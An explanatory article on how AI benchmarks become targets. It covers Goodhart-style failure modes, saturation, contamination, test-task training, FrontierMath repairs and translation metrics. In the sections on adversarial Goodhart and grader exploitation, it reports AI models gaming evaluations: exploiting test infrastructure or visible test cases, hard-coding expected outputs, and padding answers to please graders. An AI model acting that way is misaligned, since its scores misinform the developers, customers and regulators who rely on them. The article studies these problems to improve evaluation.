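# Replacing a widely used AI evaluation metric without creating a new single target

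## How an evaluation metric becomes a target

An AI evaluation metric is a number computed from a system's performance on a task, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers, customers and regulators rely on these numbers to compare systems whose quality they cannot judge by looking. A metric becomes a target when developers try to raise it because reputation, money or approval depends on it. The score may then rise without the system getting better, and the same can happen with a replacement metric.

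MMLU and its successor show the usual course of a widely used test. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and MMLU's metric is accuracy. Random guessing would score about 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached about 44% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. Other developers' models soon reached the high eighties too, and a one-point lead no longer meant much. MMLU-Pro followed in 2024, with ten options per question and more problems that require reasoning. GPT-4o scored about 88% on MMLU but about 73% on MMLU-Pro. The leading models closed most of that gap in under two years.

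The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam next, in early 2025. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, and the organisers kept a question only if the leading models of the day failed it. This is part of the reason the best models initially scored below 10%. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro working without tools. Frontier models have improved a good deal since then, so 37.5% is a minimum for the current top score.

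A suite is a set of benchmarks whose results are reported side by side, such as a model's accuracy on each of the three tests. Averaging the three accuracies into one number produces a composite index, and each benchmark in the index is a constituent. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by a metric or an index, so developers can compete for the top rank.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

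Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, met this problem in monetary policy. Around 1970, he and his colleagues found that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. This was true of both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits), and the Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure. The Bank also used the finding to argue for dropping direct controls on bank lending, partly because a stable relation would mean that interest rates were enough to control the money supply. Then, in 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than the relation predicted. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of this growth to the change of regime itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, while critics blamed lax policy. The relation for M1 stayed stable.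 In most developed countries, the relation broke down most for whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

That observation lay behind Goodhart's remark at a conference in Australia in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later called it a "jocular footnote". The evidence for it comes from a few countries in a few disturbed years, though the contrast between chosen and unchosen aggregates is better evidence than most later users of the law have offered. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities are real rather than flukes in the data, but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

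Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a related conclusion, probably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to particular items on the final test. Most observers found that scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils on similar items from other tests. Both issues have come up again with language models, which can be trained on a benchmark's own test items or on similar ones.

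The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects to get one.

The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's is about inference. When a policymaker relies on a statistical relation, the rules change and old data stop being predictive, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's is about people who exploit the indicator, a contrast that Manheim (2020) also draws in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Campbell's also includes damage to the activity itself, which for AI implies that a bad target will harm the models or the research as well as the score. Campbell's claim is a matter of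 degree, and Goodhart's is qualified by "tend to". Strathern's sentence leaves out both the qualification and the mechanism, which makes it easy to remember but hard to test. Metric designers need a version that allows for degrees, because they need to know how fast a measure loses its value and under how much pressure.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. They describe a "regulator" who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and selects whatever scores above some threshold on M.

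Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Suppose M equals G plus a random error with mean zero. Choosing a high M then means choosing a high G and also a high error. If both are normally distributed around an average a, the expected goal for a system that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = a + r(m − a),

where r is the share of the variance in M that comes from real differences in G. Take a leaderboard on which three quarters of the variance reflects ability and one quarter reflects luck with the particular questions. A model that scores 8 points above average is then, on expectation, 6 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also mild, since the higher scorer is still the better bet, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to beat: apply Bayes' rule and shrink the estimate.

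How mild the effect is depends on the distribution of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so the highest scorers are worse choices than those slightly below them. Leaked answers could plausibly produce such errors by greatly raising a few scores and leaving most unchanged. The result is a theorem about a simple model, and whether real leaderboards have such tails is an empirical question.

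Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric outside the range in which anyone checked its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reads winds stronger than it was built to measure. Similarly, if 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that knows everything scores about 95%. Between 40% and 80%, a higher score is still good evidence of more knowledge, but to climb from 95% to 98% a model must match some of the wrong keys. Shrinking the estimate does not help, because the relation between score and knowledge has changed, and data from weaker models do not reveal the change.

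In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives a hypothetical case in which answer length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A developer who optimises against a preference model that has learned to favour length will get longer answers but not better ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills general test-taking skill, which raises marks on two tests at once and probably lowers the correlation between them. A developer who drills a model on choosing among lettered options does much the same to two multiple-choice benchmarks.

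Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. The maintainer of a leaderboard wants to know which model is best, while a developer wants to be first and knows the scoring rule, so it makes sense for the developer to commission thousands of training questions in the style of the benchmark. The model can also be such a party. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial case aside because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the evaluation group METR of frontier models exploiting the evaluation's infrastructure or its visible test cases instead of doing the task. The survey adds that such cases come from particular tasks and set-ups and don't show how common the behaviour is.

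The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to the classification on two grounds: the original law was not about the regressional case, and "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection seems right as history, since noise existed before the Bank of England targeted £M3. But the regressional effect still matters as a baseline, because some of a winner's lead will disappear on a second test even if everyone was honest. The breadth of the adversarial category is a more practical problem. Manheim and Garrabrant let the second party work through any of the other mechanisms, and the label also depends on whose goal is at stake. Tuning for long answers is a causal mistake when a developer misreads its own internal metric, but it is adversarial when the developer knowingly tunes for length to climb someone else's leaderboard. Ulurmak and Kurban ask for evidence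 of the mechanism before anyone applies a label, because several mechanisms could produce the same suspicious score.

### Gaming and saturation

Gaming a metric means raising its score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. AI developers can do this in four main ways, some of which require much more intent than others.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, unlike the Texarkana contractors' deliberate use of test material. Developers train language models on text collected from the web, where people also post benchmark questions, and a developer who does not filter carefully will include those questions in the training data. The model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

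Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of question a benchmark asks, without using the actual questions. This was the disputed part of the Texarkana case, and it is still disputed because practice on hard physics problems may improve a model's physics as well as its score. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes the bad outcome, in which the benchmark gradually comes to measure familiarity with its own structure. It compares this to coaching in human testing, where a score stays useful only while it reflects more than adaptation to the format. The paper argues by analogy and doesn't measure how large the effect is in AI. Preparation that also improves results on other tests of the same ability is surely ordinary training, and only the part that doesn't carry over should count as gaming.

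A developer can also run one model under a dozen prompts, or enter several variants of a model, and publish only the best result. No individual score is false, but the developer is deliberately exploiting the regressional effect, because picking the highest score favors those raised by luck.

The remaining route is to exploit the grader, which is the program, person or model that marks the answers. If an automatic grader runs submitted code on a fixed set of visible test cases, a system can write code that only returns the expected outputs for those cases. If the grader is a person or another language model that favors long, confident answers, a system can make its answers longer and more confident. A private test set, which withholds the questions from developers and the public, would prevent much contamination, but it would not stop systems from exploiting a grader's known preferences.

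Saturation, a separate problem, occurs when leading systems score so alike that a benchmark no longer distinguishes them. This can happen because the systems have genuinely become good at the task. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the scores need not be near 100%, because saturation depends on how close the top systems' scores are to each other. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of roughly one percentage point from the sampling of questions alone, so a one-point lead between two such models is weak evidence that one is better. Developers and researchers often don't report this uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban note that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

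Saturation is common among widely used benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 preprint that placed 29 of the 60 it examined in its high or very high saturation classes. The saturation rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two years old, a smaller difference than one might expect if saturation depended only on age.

Gaming and saturation can each occur without the other. If one developer trains on leaked answers, its system may score far above the rest, and the benchmark then separates systems very well but ranks them wrongly. Honest progress by every developer produces a saturated benchmark on which every score is accurate. The rise in MMLU scores from 44% to the high eighties could reflect any mix of real learning, contamination and practice on the format. It is impossible to determine the mix from the scores alone, so diagnosing an old metric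 requires separate tests. The remedy depends on what those tests show, because harder questions will restore the spread of scores on a saturated benchmark but do not affect the motive for gaming.

That motive is the difficulty with any replacement. MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam gave developers new targets, but high scores still brought customers, investment and headlines. Manheim distinguishes two tasks in building better metrics: bringing the metric closer to the true goal, and keeping people from gaming whatever difference remains. A harder exam addresses at most the first. Campbell, like many others, assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956. The Bank of England's experience also gives some reason for doubt. M1 held steady in 1973 while the Bank was watching £M3, so M1 would have looked like a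 very attractive successor at the time. Candidates for a new AI metric also tend to have good records from a time when nobody had a reason to target them.

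## Deciding whether to repair, supplement or replace the old metric

A maintainer who suspects that a benchmark has stopped working can run four tests to find the cause. The first is to check published scores to see whether the benchmark still separates the leading models. The second is to have experts check the questions for errors. The third is to compare scores on the old questions with scores on newly written ones. The fourth is to give every model the same training and see whether the ranking changes. Each test takes more resources than the one before, so it makes sense to run them in this order.

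### Separation among the leading models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that large developers had published since 2022, and dropped any without a usable leaderboard. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, along with the scores of its top five models.

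Their measure compares the spread of those five scores with the noise in them. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n′],

where n′ is an adjusted number of questions. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index about 0.92.

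The saturation index depends heavily on the adjustment to the number of questions. The usual formula would use all 500 questions in MATH-500, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root, about 22, because otherwise the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would almost automatically look unsaturated. With all 500, the standard error for MATH-500 falls to about 0.7 points and the index to about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Yet the one-point gap is still only 1.4 standard errors, short of the conventional 1.96, so the labels are a poor guide to whether a lead is real. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class (there are five), though the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the finding that 29 of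 60 benchmarks are highly saturated depends on settings such as this one.

A maintainer with the raw answers can improve on this index by counting how often exactly one of two models answers a question correctly. Suppose the models score around 90% and differ by two points. If their errors were independent, the lead would need about 1,700 questions to reach 1.96 standard errors. If exactly one model is right on only 6% of the questions, about 570 are enough. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the choice of prompt and incidental differences in procedure can also move scores by as much as the gap between models, so the maintainer should repeat the runs under several reasonable prompts.

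When the top models' scores are too close to rank, the next step depends on how high those scores are. Akhtar and colleagues reserve "saturation" for cases where the top models are also near the benchmark's ceiling, and call a tie at a lower level "stagnation". Their index doesn't distinguish the two, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. A better generation of models might separate again on such a benchmark. It would be wasteful to replace it before checking whether faulty questions are lowering every model's score.

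The study also tested which design features go with longer life.

| Design feature | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older benchmarks are more saturated: the mean index is 0.51 below two years and 0.60 above five | Weak alone (not statistically significant), but consistent in a joint analysis of all the features |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks are less saturated | Consistent, but partly built into the index |
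| Private questions | No detectable difference | Very weak: 4 private benchmarks against 56 public ones |
| Open-ended answers | No meaningful difference from closed formats such as multiple choice | Moderate: 31 against 28, of similar age |
| Free wording instead of templates | No significant difference | Moderate: 46 against 14, of similar age |
| Several languages | Less saturated in the raw comparison | Weak: the multilingual benchmarks are 16 months younger on average |
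| Expert-written questions | Less saturated at comparable ages | Suggestive: the groups differ in age, and a few long-lived benchmarks carry the result |

The formula guarantees part of the result for size, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index, even if the models' scores stay the same. Writing more questions is still sound advice. Popularity made no significant difference once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age. They suggest that developers' repeated optimisation against a fixed test compresses the scores over time, but concede that their data do not identify the cause. Older benchmarks may have been easier from the start.

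Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that private questions do not prevent saturation, but their study had only four private benchmarks, enough to detect only a very large difference. It therefore gives little reason to expect that keeping questions private either will or won't prevent saturation. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether private questions prevent contamination, since models that have never seen the questions can all reach 98% on a private test.

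If models tie near the top because they have mastered the task, the maintainer can stop using the benchmark for ranking. If they tie because the benchmark has too few questions, adding more of the same difficulty is enough. The maintainer has to look at the questions to tell which is the case.

### Errors in the questions

FrontierMath shows how much a repair can change. It is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

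Epoch AI first estimated that about 1 in 20 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark contained an error. In May 2026, it added a notice to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which left 338. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, about eight times the first estimate, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the benchmark. Checking a sample is therefore not enough to establish that an expert-written benchmark is sound.

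Those errors had probably distorted an earlier estimate of how many problems AI models could solve. When GPT-5 was one of the leading models, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch guessed that even with endless repetition, those models would level off below 70%. If every error that Epoch later addressed had made the official answer unreachable, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58%. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since a model can sometimes reach the official answer to a badly worded problem. Still, errors in the benchmark very likely explain part of the models' apparent limit.

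The repair changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings on the new version and higher scores for all models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the day of release with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. A user who only wanted to know which model was better at mathematics therefore lost little by relying on the faulty version, but anyone who read its scores as the share of hard mathematics that AI could do was badly misled.

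The correction also removed most of the remaining room for scores to improve. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, 41 of them private, and a score of 88% on the private problems has a standard error of about five percentage points. The tier can therefore separate two strong models reliably only if their scores are far apart. The errors had hidden how close the benchmark was to saturation, so maintainers who repair a benchmark need to rerun the separation test afterwards.

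Epoch has since supplemented FrontierMath with much harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, on a budget of $300 per problem. This avoids the problem of a faulty answer key because there isn't one, though a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean would still matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, about two problems, and the other four systems scored zero. The benchmark can therefore measure a lot of future progress, but it does little to rank current systems.

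The way reviewers search for errors can bias the corrections. If they look mainly at problems that strong models fail, as OpenAI did in its audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they will find answer keys that reject correct work and miss those that accept wrong work, so their corrections will push scores up. Checking a random sample of the problems that models pass would catch some of the wrong answers that were accepted. The maintainer should also audit any automatic grader, since a grader that misreads answers distorts scores just as a wrong key does.

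Repair is the right choice when the maintainer can fix errors one by one and rescore every model. If the task itself is flawed, for instance because the questions don't have the single right answer that the scoring rule assumes, correcting individual items won't help and the benchmark needs replacing.

### Scores on newly written questions

A benchmark can mislead even when its questions are sound and the top models' scores are well separated, because some models may have been trained on the questions. The direct way to check is to write new questions using the same method and compare each model's scores on the old and new questions.

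Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers had compared their systems on the same test images for most of a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. In a similar replication of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

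The newest systems, which had the most tuning behind them, did not lose the most accuracy on the new images, as they should have if years of tuning had fitted the systems to the old ones. The order of the systems stayed almost the same, and a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

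In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a reason for the extra difficulty. The replication had matched new images to old ones by how often human annotators accepted the label, but it estimated that rate from a limited number of annotators per image. The estimates were noisy, so some images looked easier than they were, and the replication included harder images than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. This is regressional Goodhart again, this time in the replication. A fall in scores on new questions is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless the new questions have been shown to be as easy as the old ones.

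The same test gave a different result for language models. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, commissioned about 1,200 new problems, known as GSM1k. People wrote them without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often humans solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (an early version of the paper gave 13), and in several model families almost every size did worse. Many models, especially the leading ones, showed little or no drop.

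The researchers also checked whether memorisation could explain the drops. A model that had memorised GSM8K should assign an unusually high probability to the text of its problems, and the models that assigned a higher probability did tend to show larger drops. The relation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains some of the drops but not all. All the models could still solve many problems that could not have been in their training data.

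On ImageNet, every system lost a similar amount, so the ranking stayed largely the same. On GSM1k, the losses differed between model families, and a model that loses 8 points falls behind any rival that started less than 8 points behind it and lost nothing. How the drops vary between models is therefore more informative than their average size. Small differences need caution, because with about 1,200 questions in each test and accuracy around 80%, a three-point drop could be due to chance.

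A uniform drop suggests the maintainer can keep the ranking but should stop quoting the score as a general level of ability. Uneven drops suggest contamination or narrow practice. If the questions have leaked but the task is still worth measuring, new questions in the same format are enough. Both studies are old, and neither shows how the leading models of 2026 would do on fresh versions of current benchmarks.

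### Equal training for every model

New questions cannot reveal training on the test task, because a model that has practised thousands of arithmetic word problems will do well on new ones too. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for such practice in the data used to adapt LLaMA into two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Vicuna, which had seen 33 examples, improved on LLaMA by 10.6%, while Alpaca, which had seen none, improved by 3.1%. This suggests that very little practice can matter, but the two models' training data also differed in other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the difference.

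Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt designed a more controlled test in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They compared several dozen open models released before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models did better on MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same large set of task-related examples and tested them again, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. On these two benchmarks, most of the newer models' apparent improvement for a given amount of computation may therefore have come from better preparation for the test.

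A follow-up by Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Different benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to measure similar skills, but the rankings agreed much better once the models were given the common training. Some of the disagreement had evidently come from how well each model happened to be prepared for each benchmark. Adding benchmarks may therefore provide less new information than the differences in their rankings suggest.

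The method also has weaknesses. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) argues that the result depends on which training data the tester picks. Training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores on reasoning tasks. The training data supplied with MMLU mostly train reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. This mismatch weakens the MMLU half of the 2024 result. In specialised fields such as clinical decision-making, the tester would have to pay experts to write training examples. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning at test time that needs no separate training set.

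Access is another obstacle. Testers can train open models as they like, but the developers of most leading commercial models don't release the weights. This makes the test hardest to run on the models at the top of the leaderboard, where the ranking matters most.

The maintainer should also consider what the ranking is for. Common training measures a model's potential, meaning how good it becomes after equal preparation. This is what a company wants to know if it plans to adapt a model to its own work. A customer who will use the model as it comes benefits from the developer's preparation, provided it helps with the customer's work and not only with the test. If the ranking changes under common training, the maintainer should not immediately conclude that the original ranking was wrong, because it may have measured something different.

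### Hardt's defence of shared benchmarks

Hardt, who co-wrote both papers on common training, criticises benchmarks but also defends them. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and according to the magazine he thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. His defence, developed in his book on the subject, rests largely on rankings. Absolute scores seldom carry over to new data, but the order of the models often does, and the order is what researchers need to choose between methods.

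A simple model shows when this works. Let xᵢ be model i's score on the old benchmark and yᵢ its score on a new one, with

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + uᵢ.

The function f is the same for all models and increases with the score, so it can make the test harder or easier without changing the models' order. The term uᵢ is whatever helps or harms a specific model, such as leaked answers or practice on the format. Two models stay in the same order unless the difference in their u terms outweighs the difference in f.

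ImageNet fits this well. Nearly all the systems had learned from the same training images, so no team had much of an advantage in preparation, and the new photographs were harder for every system. FrontierMath fits too, since an error in the answer key will usually count against every model that solves the problem correctly. GSM1k is a partial exception because the u terms were large for some model families. A more serious problem for the defence is Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's finding that the advantage from preparation went systematically to newer models. This biased the comparison between old and new models, and averaging over more models would not remove the bias.

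So the defence holds best where developers start from similar training data, but developers of language models now choose their own. Hardt's two papers on common training are an attempt to restore that similarity. The defence is also weakest on a nearly saturated benchmark. When the leaders are one point apart, a slight difference in preparation can reverse their order, though the benchmark may still separate strong models from weak ones.

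A shared target also does some good. When everyone reports results on the same test, researchers can compare methods easily, and an unfashionable method can be shown to work better. According to Quanta Magazine, an eight-layer neural network beat the competing systems on ImageNet by a wide margin in 2012 and set off the revival of neural networks. The magazine also describes a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency, on which the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped bring on years of reduced interest in AI. In both cases a common measure let people discover that a prevailing belief was wrong. These are only two episodes, and nobody knows what would have happened without the benchmarks. But they are a reason to count the loss of a common record as a disadvantage of replacement, and to prefer repair when the ranking has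 held up.

### Choosing a remedy

No study reviewed here gives a general threshold for how many errors or how much reordering is acceptable in a benchmark. A sensible limit depends on the decisions people use the benchmark to make. A maintainer who reports two-point leads as meaningful cannot accept a benchmark that favours some systems by a few points, but a regulator who only wants to exclude weak systems might. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write down the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark when they create it. Doing so makes it harder to adjust the conditions later to suit a favoured result.

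If giving every model the same training changes the ranking, another benchmark in the same format will probably have the same problem. Evaluators can supplement the old ranking with a second one made after equal training, where the models are open enough to allow it. Or they can replace the test with tasks so close to the work people want done that practising for the test is useful in itself.

A metric can have several faults at once, and the remedies in the table below can then be combined. FrontierMath, for example, needed repair and, soon afterwards, a supplement.

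| Decision | Results that point to it | What the maintainer does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Leaders differ by more than the noise, errors are few, and the order holds on new questions and after equal training | Publishes the uncertainty with each score and repeats the tests as new models appear |
| Repair | Faulty questions or grading that can be fixed item by item, or a tie caused by too few questions | Corrects, removes or adds questions, rescores every model, and tests separation again |
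| Supplement | The benchmark is sound but has little room left at the top, or the order depends on preparation that matters to some users and not to others | Keeps the old benchmark and adds harder tasks or a ranking after equal training |
| Replace | Uneven drops on new questions, a scoring rule that does not suit the task, or a lead that comes from practice with no use outside the test | Writes new questions if only the old ones have leaked, or designs a new task if the format is at fault, and runs old and new side by side for a time |
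| Retire | Leading models have mastered a sound task, and nobody needs to rank them on it any longer | Stops ranking models by it, and may keep it as a minimum standard |

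## Replacing one score with another: four cases

Evaluators of machine translation, chat, coding and long software tasks have all moved from one main score to another. Each new score fixed a real fault in the old one, then developed a fault of its own. People wrote about these four cases largely because they went wrong, so the cases can show how replacements fail but not reliably how often. In translation and chat, developers optimised for the new score. In coding, the new questions had the same faults as the old ones. In task-length measurement, the model under test broke the rules so often that the evaluators could not settle on a result.

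### Translation: from matching words to learned metrics

For most of two decades, researchers compared machine translation systems by BLEU, a metric that a team at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a system's output with a reference, which is a translation written by a person. It counts what share of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference, separately for single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four. A word can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" gains nothing. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, then

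BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), with B = 1 if c ≥ r and B = e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The factor B penalises short outputs. Without it, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

Suppose the reference translation is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday". The output "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday" reverses the meaning, but it matches 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of about 0.49. "On Monday the panel turned down the plan" is a fair translation, but it scores zero because it matches only 4 of 8 words, 1 of 7 pairs and nothing longer. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such misleading scores partly average out, but the bias towards the reference's wording remains.

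The organisers of WMT, the annual conference that runs the field's main competition, left BLEU out of their 2024 automatic ranking. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) explains that string-matching metrics have agreed poorly with human judgement for years and are most misleading when comparing different types of systems.

COMET and MetricX, two of the metrics that replaced BLEU, are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Given a source text, a translation and usually a reference, they predict the rating a person would give. They can therefore score a good paraphrase highly. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, found that metrics built on pre-trained language representations could outperform crowd workers at judging translations. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023)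 cautions that although trained metrics correlate well with human judgement, they are black boxes that sometimes behave unexpectedly.

Because the learned metrics are quick to compute and follow human judgement, developers began using them not only to rank systems but also to select training data, reward models during training, and choose among candidate translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for cases where developers shape a system with a metric and then evaluate it with the same metric or a related one. Several of the researchers work at Unbabel, which developed both COMET and one of the systems they criticise, so their criticism goes against their own interest.

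In their first experiment, they trained copies of a small language model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the top scores of one of three learned metrics. Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on data selected using that metric. On most metrics, all three selections beat the random one, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores could not show which selection was best.

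The effect was stronger when a metric chose the final output. In this method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system writes 20 candidate translations, scores each against the others as if they were references, and outputs the one with the highest average. These are Pombal and colleagues' results for English to Chinese, with BLEURT as another learned metric:

| How the system chose its output | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
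|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, no metric | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| Selection by COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

A COMET gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. But here BLEURT fell slightly while COMET rose. The fall in BLEU proves little by itself, since BLEU also penalises good paraphrases, and earlier studies found that people tend to prefer translations chosen by this method. So some of the COMET gain is real, but the score exaggerates it. Pombal and colleagues found the same exaggeration when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition.

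Tuning with one metric and evaluating with another works badly when the two metrics share training data and design. Selecting outputs by BLEURT also made COMET scores higher than expected from a string-matching metric, though by less than selecting by COMET did. In the 2024 competition, Unbabel's Tower-v2 used COMET to choose its outputs and came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. For comparisons that involved Tower-v2, COMET's agreement with the human ranking was 0.828 on a scale where 1 is perfect. MetricX reached 0.822 and a third learned metric 0.820, so switching to either of them would not have helped.

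Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that predicts a system's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, based on how those scores relate in systems that COMET had not influenced. The main version also reached 0.828, and on comparisons between the strongest systems it improved agreement only from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only metrics with access to a reference reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 variants.

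#### Five metrics against one trained system

The organisers of the 2025 competition averaged several metrics to limit this problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, AutoRank. For most language pairs, it rescales five scores and gives them equal weight: one from MetricX, two from relatives of COMET, and two from language models prompted to act as judges. The organisers warned in advance that the learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that some participants had used the judging prompt as a training reward.

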